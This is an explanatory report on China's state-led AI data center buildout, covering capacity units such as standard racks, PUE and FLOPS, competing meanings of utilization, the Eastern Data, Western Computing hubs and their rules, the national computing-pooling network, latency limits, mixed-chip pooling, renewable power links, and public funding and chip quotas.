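# China's state-led data center buildout, its canceled projects, and US permitting limits

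## What a data center is made of, and how its capacity and use are measured

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Most data centers store files, run websites and host business software. An AI data center, which Chinese officials call an intelligent computing center, holds mainly AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for training or running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series.

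The Chinese government plans a national network of data centers. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing (EDWC) program, launched in 2022, directs new construction to eight regions so that western provinces with cheap land and power can take on computing work from the crowded east. Central and local authorities subsidize the buildings and steer operators toward Chinese chips. Even so, sponsors have canceled many local projects, and other sites are idle. In the United States, private companies choose the sites and pay for them, but they depend on local zoning boards, permitting agencies and grid operators, any of which can delay a project.

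China's data center buildout and US permitting limits both bear on how much usable computing each country can bring online. Comparing them takes care because planners count racks, engineers count megawatts, and chip buyers count operations per second. People in the Chinese industry also use "utilization" in at least five senses.

### What a working site needs

Bringing a gigawatt of AI computing equipment into service costs about $38 billion, according to *Methodology*, the research organization Epoch AI's account of how it tracks individual sites. Roughly $12 billion of that pays for the land, the building and the utility works, and $26 billion pays for servers and networking. A data center that is finished except for its servers and networking therefore accounts for about a third of the total spending but can't yet do any computing.

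Power is the biggest factor in where a data center can go. An AI data center needs a substation with spare capacity and usually backup generators. Chinese cities can ration power directly. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice on new data centers, *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021), the city decided which projects received an energy allocation. It could take the allocation back if, four months after selection, a sponsor had not prepared for the energy review and for construction and had no good reason for the delay.

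Cooling limits which buildings can house racks of AI chips, so an owner cannot simply move them into a half-empty hosting center. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid coolant to plates mounted on the chips.

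A site also needs an internal and an external network. The internal network links the accelerators so that they can work on a single job. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators with slow links and crude scheduling may accomplish less than a well-tuned cluster of 200, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The external network connects the site to its users. In Shanghai, telecom carriers could connect only data centers that had complete construction paperwork and had passed the energy and safety reviews.

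The choice of accelerator chip affects who will buy a data center's computing power. Most AI engineers work with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A company that rents other chips has to adapt its models and retrain its staff, and Huxiu describes clients who decline because that work could cost more than the cheaper computing saves. Location is also a problem. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, says that places with cheap power lack customers, who are in places short of power.

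### The Chinese bodies involved, and US export controls

Several Chinese institutions control these inputs.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central planning agency and leads the planning of EDWC.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses data centers and publishes national computing totals. One of its stated aims is to reduce overcapacity at individual sites, as a translator's note from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, explains. Overcapacity here means capacity that cannot find paying or productive use at a price covering its costs.
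- The National Data Administration, which dates from 2023, works on the national integrated computing network, a plan to link separate data centers so that operators can monitor, schedule and sell their computing power as one pool.
- The state telecom carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) own the long-distance networks and run many data centers themselves.
- Local governments allocate land, administer energy quotas and often invest through companies they own.

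The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 action plan on data center energy use, gives the NDRC, MIIT, the National Data Administration and the National Energy Administration overlapping duties by making them jointly responsible for arranging where data centers go. Local governments also have their own reasons to build. A computing center can count as an asset of a state-owned company, bring in policy funds and bank credit, and help a city attract other investors. According to Huxiu, this encourages officials to build first and look for users afterwards.

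Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced accelerators and the equipment for making them, so a Chinese project can have land, power and permits but still lack the chips its customers want. The US has revised these export controls several times, sometimes to loosen them. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) describes a limited relaxation early in 2026, when Washington allowed some chip sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Weeks later Beijing authorized the AI company DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

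### Training, inference and location

Customers buy computing for two main purposes, training and inference. Training builds a model. Thousands of accelerators work on one job for weeks and exchange results constantly, so they need fast links and usually sit on one site. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. Each request is small, and any center with suitable chips can handle it.

Training and inference call for centers of different sizes. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's think tank, estimates that pretraining a large general model requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end accelerators. Small and medium-sized centers, with perhaps a hundredth to a tenth of that computing power, are enough for inference or for adapting smaller models. Many Chinese cities planned their centers in 2023 and 2024 with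 training in mind. A center with 1,000 accelerators is too small to pretrain a leading model, so if it was planned for that purpose, its owner has to find a different kind of customer.

Sources disagree about how much location matters. Huxiu gives the usual Chinese view, that training can go to western provinces with cheap power while inference has to stay near users to keep delays short. Officials have set targets for these delays. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) calls for delays of no more than 1 millisecond between important computing sites within a city. The Shenzhen municipal government allows 10 milliseconds to the hub at Gui'an, in the southwestern province of Guizhou.

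Epoch AI compares network delays with the time a model takes to respond. A signal covers the 10,000 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, whereas a model writing 100 words a second takes about 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Based on those figures, distance alone is a weak explanation for why a data center in western China cannot find language-model customers. It better explains a lack of customers for self-driving vehicles, factory control or financial trading, where milliseconds matter.

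### Racks, megawatts and petaflops

Chinese agencies usually give the size of a data center in standard racks. A rack is the cabinet that holds servers, but a *standard* rack is a unit of power whose size varies. Under the *2025年度国家绿色数据中心评价指标体系*, the scoring rules for national green data centers, applicants divide the total design power of their installed racks by 2.5 kilowatts to get the number of standard racks. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization used 6 kilowatts, so its 2021 plan for about 30,000 new standard racks meant 180 megawatts, compared with 75 megawatts if each rack were 2.5 kilowatts.

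Megawatts look more straightforward, but they too need a label. Epoch AI separates four nested quantities: the power of the GPUs, of the servers that contain them, of all computing equipment (IT power), and of the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The standard link between the last two is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which MIIT defines as

PUE = total electricity used by the data center ÷ electricity used by its IT equipment,

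generally averaged over a year. At a PUE of 1.4, every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers comes with another 0.4 for everything else. MIIT gave a national average of 1.42 for June 2025, as Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) relates; Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers that year, according to Epoch AI. To size a grid connection one needs the ratio at peak load, which is somewhat higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. For this Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere.

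PUE measures only overhead. The electricity an idle server uses counts in the denominator as IT electricity, just as it would if the server were doing productive work. Zheng, in Yicai Global, would replace the ratio with the number of useful tokens (word fragments) a language model generates per watt.

Computing power is measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A petaflop (PFLOPS) is 10^15 of these and an exaflop (EFLOPS) is 10^18. The same chip has several ratings because it works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) associates 64-bit numbers (FP64) with scientific calculation, 32-bit (FP32) with graphics and 16-bit (FP16) with AI, and converts AI computing into FP32 before adding it to the rest. The Shenzhen municipal government sets separate targets for general, AI and supercomputing capacity,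 each in its own format. Manufacturers may also quote speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. This doubles the rating but does not apply to most work. Epoch AI leaves sparsity out and expresses every site's computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 2 PFLOPS.

A hall's stated capacity can vary widely with the unit used and the hardware installed. A hypothetical hall with 10 megawatts of IT power counts as 4,000 standard racks at 2.5 kilowatts each, or about 1,670 by Shanghai's measure, but it can power fewer than 100 NVL72 racks. If the owner installs H100s, the hall can run about 7,850 of them, based on a rating of 700 watts per chip and Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.82 to allow for other hardware. Those chips provide 7.8 EFLOPS in 16-bit numbers, 15.5 in 8-bit numbers, or 31 if the seller quotes 8-bit performance with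 sparsity. If the hall is instead filled with ordinary servers, at an assumed 250 watts per processor, it provides 0.08 EFLOPS by MIIT's rule of thumb that 500,000 server processors make one EFLOPS.

The same gap appears in official rules. The *2025年度国家绿色数据中心评价指标体系* (2025 National Green Data Center Evaluation Index System) gives the same marks for scale to a center with 3,000 standard racks and to one with 100 PFLOPS of 16-bit AI computing. That many racks implies 7.5 megawatts, whereas about 100 H100s, drawing some 130 kilowatts, would supply the 100 PFLOPS.

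National totals need the same caution. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) cites National Data Administration figures of 13.73 million standard racks and 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in China at the end of 2025. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the racks come to about 34 gigawatts. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues for the consultancy Rystad Energy, gives a close estimate of 32 gigawatts. This makes the rack count a fair guide to power, but it covers data centers of every kind. Six months earlier, MIIT had counted 10.85 million racks and 788 EFLOPS. Racks grew by about 27% while intelligent computing doubled, presumably because the new racks held far more accelerators, though the two agencies may also count differently.

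Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, report MIIT's figure for June 2026 but don't give the number format. The total equals about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counts in 16-bit numbers, or half as many if it counts in 8-bit numbers. Totals of this kind may also include chips that aren't in use. For its 2021 estimate of the world's AI computing, CAICT added up six years of chip shipments, so it counted chips in warehouses the same as chips in use.

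### Five meanings of utilization

Huxiu lists five measures that people in the Chinese industry call utilization:

1. The rack-up rate is the share of racks with equipment installed.
2. The power-on rate is the share of installed machines that are running.
3. Chip utilization is how heavily the running accelerators are loaded.
4. Effective training utilization is the share of that activity that advances the model, after time lost to waiting for data, recovering from faults and saving progress.
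5. Commercial utilization is the share of capacity that brings in orders and cash.

A hypothetical data center has 1,000 identical racks. The operator has put servers in 600 of them and keeps 450 running. The accelerators in those 450 are busy 40% of the time, equivalent to 180 racks at full load. Half of that activity is useful training, and the rest goes to delays and restarts. Customers pay for 150 racks, and university groups use some of the others for free.

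| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | 600 of 1,000 racks | 60% |
| Power-on rate | 450 of 600 | 75% |
| Chip utilization | 180 of 450 | 40% |
| Effective training utilization | 90 of 180 | 50% |
| Commercial utilization | 150 of 600 | 25% |
| Useful work as a share of installed computing | 90 of 600 | 15% |

A local official who counts filled racks can truthfully call this center 60% used, while an engineer who measures the share of installed computing power doing productive work would say 15%. This report calls the engineer's measure "effective utilization." Measured against all 1,000 racks, the figure would be 9%. Huxiu, citing a state newspaper, describes a similar real case in which under half the racks were filled and the installed servers were less than 30% used.

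No site reaches 100% on every measure. The large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For training, the *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, a Chinese government list of research tasks, sets a 2026 goal of at least 95% effective training time on clusters of 10,000 accelerators. That goal is for new software and is weak evidence of what an ordinary municipal center achieves.

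Chinese official documents mostly use the rack-up rate, but they define it in more than one way. *名词解释*, a glossary on the Beijing city government's website, defines "data center utilization" as racks in use divided by total racks. The *2025年度国家绿色数据中心评价指标体系* is stricter in that it counts a rack only if its equipment is powered and running. The invented center would then score 45% and earn no marks. But the scoring is also lenient, because it divides by the racks already installed, and an applicant needs to have installed only half the racks in the design. A center designed for 10,000 racks, with 5,000 installed and 4,000 running, has a rate of 80% and earns full marks.

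English sources add to the confusion. The published translation of MIIT's 2023 plan renders the Chinese term for rack-up rate as "availability rate", which an engineer would take to mean the share of time a system is running. The 2024 action plan set a national rack-up target of at least 60% by the end of 2025. Uptime Institute (2025), an industry advisory body, describes what appears to be the same target as a call to use 60% of power capacity. A center with 60% of its racks filled would reach that level only if every filled rack drew its full design power.

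## Policy documents: how China's national computing network is meant to work

The 60% rack-up target is one condition in a design that the Chinese government has set out since 2020 in a series of plans, opinions and notices. Some rules cover where data centers go, how efficient they must be and what power they use. Others cover pooling, in which operators would connect the data centers so that a customer in Shanghai could buy computing from a center in Gansu without having to consider its location. The rules for buildings are older, more exact and easier to enforce than the rules for pooling.

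### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The NDRC set out the network's layout in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), its implementation plan for computing hubs. It adopted the plan on May 24, 2021 and published it two days later, according to Liu Jiamin (2021), a researcher at the Japanese financial group Mizuho. The planners wanted most large data centers in places rich in renewable energy, and they warned against a rush into construction and blind investment before the building boom began.

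In February 2022 the government designated eight regions as hubs and approved ten clusters, or zones for building data centers, inside them, according to China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022). The clusters in the table come from a map in *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian research center.

| Hub | Clusters | Main purpose in the 2021 plan |
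|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serve heavy regional demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Serve heavy regional demand |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Serve heavy regional demand |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Serve heavy regional demand |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Take work that can wait from the whole country |
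| Guizhou | Gui'an | Take work that can wait from the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Take work that can wait from the whole country |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Take work that can wait from the whole country |

Four of the eight hubs are centers of demand, and three of those are in the east. The eight hubs together held more than 80% of China's intelligent computing at the end of March 2026, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a People's Daily article reprinted by the Hunan provincial government. That figure combines eastern hubs, including the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, with western ones such as Gansu, so it cannot show whether capacity moved west.

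### Sorting work by delay

The NDRC assigned work to places according to how long a user can wait for data to cross the network. Its 2021 limits are for one-way delay, measured end to end, and they apply "in principle":

- Data centers inside cities take the most urgent work, such as high-frequency trading, virtual reality, connected vehicles and automated factories, with a delay of up to 10 milliseconds.
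- Clusters take work that involves frequent exchanges with users, such as securities, telemedicine, video calls and AI inference, with a delay of up to 20 milliseconds.
- The clusters in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia give priority to background processing, offline analysis, backup and other work that isn't in real time.
- Regions outside the hubs build on a moderate scale for local needs.

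The 2021 plan does not mention training AI models. By October 2023, MIIT wanted intelligent computing centers concentrated in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry, which extended the plan's logic to training. The planned division of work seems to have held at Zhongwei, which mainly handles disaster recovery and non-real-time work from the east, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026).

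### Conditions for hubs and new projects

The NDRC and other agencies set numerical targets for the network in a late-2021 low-carbon plan for data centers and 5G, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, and in the 2024 action plan on data center energy use.

| Condition | Late-2021 plan | 2024 action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Local rack-up rate below which officials should not plan new clusters or large centers | 50% | 50% |
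| National rack-up rate by the end of 2025 | No figure | At least 60% |
| PUE of new centers in hubs by 2025 | Below 1.25 | No higher than 1.2 |
| PUE of new large centers nationally by 2025 | Below 1.3 | No higher than 1.25 |
| Green electricity in new hub centers by the end of 2025 | No figure | Over 80% |
| Hubs' share of new computing power by the end of 2025 | No figure | At least 60% |

The 80% and 60% figures in the last two rows date from December 2023, when five agencies issued opinions on the national network. China Daily's *国家算力网 national computing power network* (2023) summarizes those opinions.

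The late-2021 plan also aimed to raise the utilization of western data centers from 30% to more than 50% by 2025, so officials knew about the low utilization before they launched EDWC. TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, put the program's rack use at 63%, which is above the 60% target.

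Global Times reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.34 for China's largest computing facilities at the end of 2025. The average includes older buildings, so it doesn't show whether new hub centers meet the limit of 1.2.

The 2024 plan encourages operators to raise their renewable share by trading green electricity and certificates, so a center credited with meeting the 80% green-power condition may still run largely on whatever the local grid supplies at a given hour. China Daily (2025) reports that Inner Mongolia's data centers used 84.57% green electricity. That is above the threshold, but the article gives only a figure for the whole region, and the condition applies to new centers.

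### Which conditions bind

None of these documents is a statute. Their force depends on whether an official can withhold something that a sponsor needs.

The government's strongest means of control is the energy review that large projects must pass. Under the 2024 plan, reviewers examine each new center's renewable energy targets, and a hub project's PUE must not exceed 1.2. Inspectors check whether sponsors complied with the review and penalize unauthorized construction. Uptime Institute describes PUE targets as essential for operating approval and licensing in key regions, although provinces can set their own timelines and incentives.

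The 50% rack-up rule is less strict. The 2024 plan rules out new large centers in areas below that level only "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and MIIT's 2023 plan called only for a stronger justification for building there. The siting rule also leaves room for exceptions. The 2024 plan calls for the EDWC map to be a rigid constraint, but it calls only for prioritizing hub clusters when siting new large centers.

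Incentives probably give local officials a stronger reason to place data centers in hub clusters than the siting rule itself does. Under the late-2021 plan, local governments should not offer land or tax concessions to new centers outside the hubs, while eligible projects inside hub clusters can get help with energy quotas. The 2024 plan adds faster energy reviews for AI centers that belong to the national layout.

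The 60% rack-up target is a national average, so no sponsor can violate it, and the plan has no penalty for a province that falls short. In 2025 the NDRC began tightening approvals for individual projects instead.

### How the pooling system works

Even a full and efficient data center may have spare computing capacity that outsiders cannot find or use. The government wants the national integrated computing network to make that capacity available through connected regional, provincial and city scheduling platforms, a National Data Administration official said in an interview that the Evenki Autonomous Banner government republished in January 2024.

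A test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen collects real-time data on computing resources across the country. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told People's Daily that nobody can schedule capacity efficiently without knowing where it is, how heavily it is loaded and how much of it is in use. A national standards committee has issued nine technical documents so that operators with different equipment can report and connect in the same way.

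MIIT is building a system of interconnection nodes with one national node and a set of regional and industry nodes. Its building plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), lays out the procedure:

1. A data center operator registers with a node's service center, which verifies the company.
2. The node assigns the operator's capacity a unique identifier, and the operator files it with the national node. Under MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), its action plan for interconnection, the code covers the owner, industry, location, type and specification of the computing.
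3. The operator connects its systems to the node through a standard interface, so that the node can see what is available.
4. A customer submits a request. The service center searches the available computing and network routes together, since a cheap center is of little use if its connection is too slow.
5. A registered reseller, such as a cloud company, a telecom carrier or the node's own operator, assigns the job and makes sure that it runs. A network company can supply a dedicated line.
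6. The node collects operating data and reports it to the national node.

Local companies and public institutions run the nodes. In each regional node, the local communications regulator builds the identifier and monitoring systems, while companies build the trading and matching systems. The arrangement resembles an exchange, in which data centers keep their own machines and offer capacity through a common market.

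In 2025 some officials described a more centralized system. Reuters reported in July that Beijing wanted a national, state-run cloud service to use surplus computing power, and that MIIT was working with the three state carriers on a platform to sell it. Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer at CAICT, had told a conference in June that a single cloud would organize and schedule everything. Chen's slides gave 2028 as the date for standardized interconnection of public computing power nationwide.

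MIIT's action plan has the same deadline but does not call for a single cloud. The ministry wants common standards and identifiers by 2026, along with connections to the public computing resources of China's leading providers. By 2028 it wants standardized interconnection of public computing to be "basically" complete. The plan does not define "public" computing, but the term presumably covers capacity offered to outside customers and excludes clusters that companies keep for themselves. The plan also calls for the market to lead the effort and the government to promote it. In June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson likewise assigned market forces the decisive role, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

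By September 2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes. The marketplace on its national service platform had more than 10,000 enterprise users, 200 service providers and 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). These figures count accounts and listings, so they do not measure how much computing was sold.

### Seven percent schedulable

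The National Data Administration's figures for the end of 2025, which Global Times reports, show how far pooling had come. The national test platform monitored 1,129 facilities and made 110,000 petaflops schedulable. Out of China's 1.59 million petaflops of intelligent computing, that is a share of

110,000 ÷ 1,590,000 ≈ 6.9%.

The calculation assumes that both figures use the same number format and that all the schedulable capacity is intelligent computing. Even then, 7% is the share the platform could assign to customers, and the share it actually assigned may be much smaller.

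Monitoring has advanced faster than scheduling. By June 2026 the Pengcheng platform monitored 1.37 million petaflops of computing capacity, or about 72% of the national total, according to the People's Daily article. Operators give up little by reporting their capacity, but opening it to outside scheduling requires them to adopt common interfaces, accept other companies' jobs and agree on prices.

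Chongqing's municipal government set a target in June 2026 of 100,000 schedulable petaflops by 2027, nearly as much as the national platform had at the end of 2025. If other hubs set and meet similar targets, the national share could rise quickly, although a city may count capacity that only its own platform can schedule.

### Testing the 20-millisecond target

Delay is the one part of the design that physics can check. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Zhongwei is about 1,650 kilometers from Shanghai, so the minimum delays are

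one way: 1,650 ÷ 200 ≈ 8.3 milliseconds

round trip: 2 × 8.3 ≈ 16.5 milliseconds.

These figures assume a straight cable and no switching equipment. Real cables follow roads, railways and valleys, so MIIT's 2023 plan allowed direct links between hub clusters up to 1.5 times the theoretical delay. If "theoretical" means the straight-line figure, the delay on a Zhongwei-Shanghai link could be 12.4 milliseconds one way and 24.8 for a round trip. The link would then meet a 20-millisecond limit only if the limit applied to one-way delay.

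The NDRC's 2021 limit is for one-way delay, a detail that English-language coverage tends to omit. CAICT also specified one-way delay in its white paper *中国综合算力评价白皮书(2023 年)* (2023), reporting that it was below 20 milliseconds between national hubs by the end of 2022. Liu Liehong announced in August 2024 that links between the eastern and western hubs met the requirement.

But in 2025, a project manager at a company that supplies servers to these centers told Reuters that many facilities, especially in the remote west, still missed the target.

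Both accounts could be accurate. Liu and CAICT described links between hubs, while the manager described individual facilities, whose delay also includes local lines and any congestion where carriers' networks meet. Some western sites are also much farther away than Zhongwei. Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, is outside the eight hubs and is about 3,300 kilometers from Shanghai. A signal would take 16.5 milliseconds one way through a straight cable, so a route about a fifth longer would use up the whole allowance.

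The official claim is credible for the hubs because the distances leave a reasonable margin. It does not prove that each center meets the limit, but the contrary evidence comes from one unnamed person, without published measurements. The government had also narrowed its goal by then. The December 2023 opinions called for a 20-millisecond network between hubs by the end of 2025, but only on a preliminary basis and within demonstration areas.

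Reuters says high-frequency trading needs a latency of 20 milliseconds, but the NDRC had assigned such trading to the 10-millisecond urban tier. A western center that misses the 20-millisecond target can still do the backup and offline analysis that the planners assigned to it.

### Why mixed chips are hard to pool

Many of the centers the government wants to connect use different accelerators. Some have Nvidia GPUs, others have Huawei's Ascend chips, and some have both. Chen told the 2025 conference that users would only need to specify how much computing and network capacity they wanted, not which chips. That is more realistic for some jobs than for others.

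Inference is easier, but someone still has to prepare a version of the model for each type of chip. AI software relies on operators, basic routines such as matrix multiplication, which engineers tune to particular hardware. A routine written for Nvidia's CUDA platform will not run directly on an Ascend chip. A library of equivalent routines can hide the difference from the customer, but engineers have to write, test and update it.

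Training a single model across both kinds of chip is much harder because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones every time they exchange results. Suppose an operator combines 500 chips with 500 others that are half as fast, and gives each the same amount of work. The group runs at the speed of 1,000 slow chips, which wastes a third of its combined computing power. Software can give the faster chips a larger share of the work, but it also has to handle differences in memory size, communication protocols and how the chips round numbers. If the chips are in different cities, the delay between sites makes each exchange take longer.

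In its action plan, MIIT treats these problems as unfinished work. The plan's tasks include developing operator libraries for new chip designs, faster links between machines, and an operating system that could train one model on 10,000 or even 100,000 mixed accelerators. The identifiers help with a simpler problem, since a scheduler can use them to check which chips a center has and avoid sending it a job its hardware cannot run. A pool that works this way is effectively several smaller pools, one for each family of chips, so a customer whose software needs Nvidia chips cannot use spare Ascend capacity.

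### Direct links to wind and solar power

The 2021 plan already supported dedicated power lines and renewable plants for data center clusters. The first large example began operating in 2026. The state power company China Datang built a 500-megawatt solar plant for a computing hub in Zhongwei, with four dedicated 110-kilovolt lines (Joshi, *China Datang Commissions 500 MW Solar Farm in Ningxia*, 2026). The lines bypass the public grid, which still relies heavily on coal (The Next Web, *China wants its green power wired straight into the data centre*, 2026).

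A 500-megawatt solar plant cannot keep a 500-megawatt data center running on its own. The plant produces nothing at night, and if it averages a fifth of its maximum output, a reasonable assumption for a sunny site, it supplies only 100 megawatts on average. The data center needs storage or another power source for the remaining hours.

Seetao, an infrastructure news site, describes a larger planned project in Gansu that combines several power sources. The 2-gigawatt plant would sit next to the province's data center cluster, with 750 megawatts of wind in the first phase. Its developers planned to integrate generation, the grid, demand and storage, and aimed to connect the plant to the grid by November 2025. Wind can produce power at night, so the combination better matches a data center's steady load.

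National policy in 2026 has moved from supporting such projects toward requiring some coordination. According to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026), the NDRC and the National Energy Administration published an energy blueprint for 2026–2030 in June that encourages, but does not require, direct green-power connections for data centers.

The two agencies went further in July with their renewable energy plan for the same period. It requires developers, for the first time, to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). This does not oblige them to build a private line, so a developer might comply with a renewable project that sells to the public grid. The requirement's effect will depend on whether officials refuse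 energy approval to developers who have no renewable project.

Local governments can help sponsors comply. Jinko Power, a Chinese solar company, announced its $3.6 billion computing center in Zhongwei in April 2026. It did not disclose where the electricity would come from, but according to Yicai, it said the city government would help it secure solar quotas and access to power.

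## Funding and chip rules, checked against purchasing records

Chinese officials can stop a data center through energy approvals and influence what goes inside it through public funding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that most Chinese data centers had received some state funding, more than $100 billion in all. Accounts of that report disagree about the period. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua says the funding began in 2021, while Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*, says it covered the previous two years. The funding would average about $50 billion a year over Thubron's period and less than half that over LB.ua's.

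### How public money reaches a project

Some support pays for construction, and some lowers the cost of running a center or renting its computing.

- State investment funds put capital into projects. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, set up an industrial fund of 2 billion yuan and had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).
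- The central government can sell special bonds, typically with terms of more than ten years, and spend the proceeds on chosen projects.
- Banks lend to developers. The developer of a 2.26 billion yuan center in Jilin province expects loans to cover about 80% of the cost, according to Baptista, in *China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres*.
- Local governments offer cheap land, mostly inside the hubs. Land is a small part of the bill for an AI site.
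- Cities give companies computing vouchers, which cover part of the price of renting accelerators. Shanghai's government announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025.
- Some provinces discount electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers, but only for those using Chinese chips.

Chinese accelerators tend to use more power for the same work, and the electricity discount offsets that added cost. If a hypothetical Chinese chip needs 40% more electricity than an Nvidia chip but its operator pays half the rate, the power bill is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times as large. The discount does not make the chip faster or its software easier to use.

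A data center earns money from vouchers only if customers rent computing from it, whereas a fund, a loan or a plot of land helps the sponsor build whether or not customers come. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy, lists vouchers among Beijing's main tools, along with an $8.2 billion fund for AI startups. That fund supports models and applications, so it can raise demand for computing but does not finance data center construction.

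### Who loses if a center fails

The owners lose money before the banks do. In Jilin, a loan for 80% of the cost would be about 1.81 billion yuan, and the owners would put in the other 452 million. If the center failed before the developer repaid any of the loan, and then sold for half of what it cost, the sale would bring in 1.13 billion yuan. The owners would lose their entire investment, and the banks would lose about 678 million yuan.

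The public can still bear much of such a loss. China's largest banks are state-owned, and a local government may own the developer or back its debts. If special bonds paid for the center, the central government must repay bondholders even if the center earns nothing. Chipmakers are better protected because they are normally paid on delivery. They lose only future orders when a center fails, so their sales can grow even while the centers that bought from them are failing.

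Officials want banks to lend more. In autumn 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng called for greater financial support for AI and the computing network, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, explains in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the latest plan is also meant to stop local officials from wasting capital on poorly planned data centers. Officials therefore have to expand credit for computing while screening out the kind of projects that easy credit encourages.

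### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The largest reported commitment of public money is a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centers across the country. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on June 9, 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting the plan. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centers and connect them by 2028.

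The money would come mainly from government debt, including ultra-long-term special bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it. Spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would be extra. Adding the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

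Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Bloomberg does not explain whether the 80% refers to the number of chips, their cost or their computing power. For example, if 80 of a center's 100 chips were Chinese and the other 20 were foreign chips three times as fast, the center would meet an 80% quota by number, but the foreign chips would supply 60 of its 140 units of computing power, or 43%.

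Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the 2 trillion yuan figure to January 2025, when the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration issued guidelines on data infrastructure. Officials predicted then that the buildout would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. But a forecast of total investment is weaker than a plan for the government to borrow most of the money. If its sources were right, Bloomberg's report added new details on financing, operators and chips.

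The plan averages about $59 billion a year over five years. Bloomberg puts leading US companies' 2026 AI spending at $725 billion, about 12 times as much. The actual gap is smaller, because the Chinese figure leaves out private companies and data centers cost less to build in China. Even so, the state plan alone would not bring Chinese spending close to the American level.

### What the government has adopted since

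A top-level decision in April 2026 placed China's national computing network among the "six networks" of essential infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). In October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines calling for an integrated national network. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* describes the guidelines but mentions no budget or chip quota.

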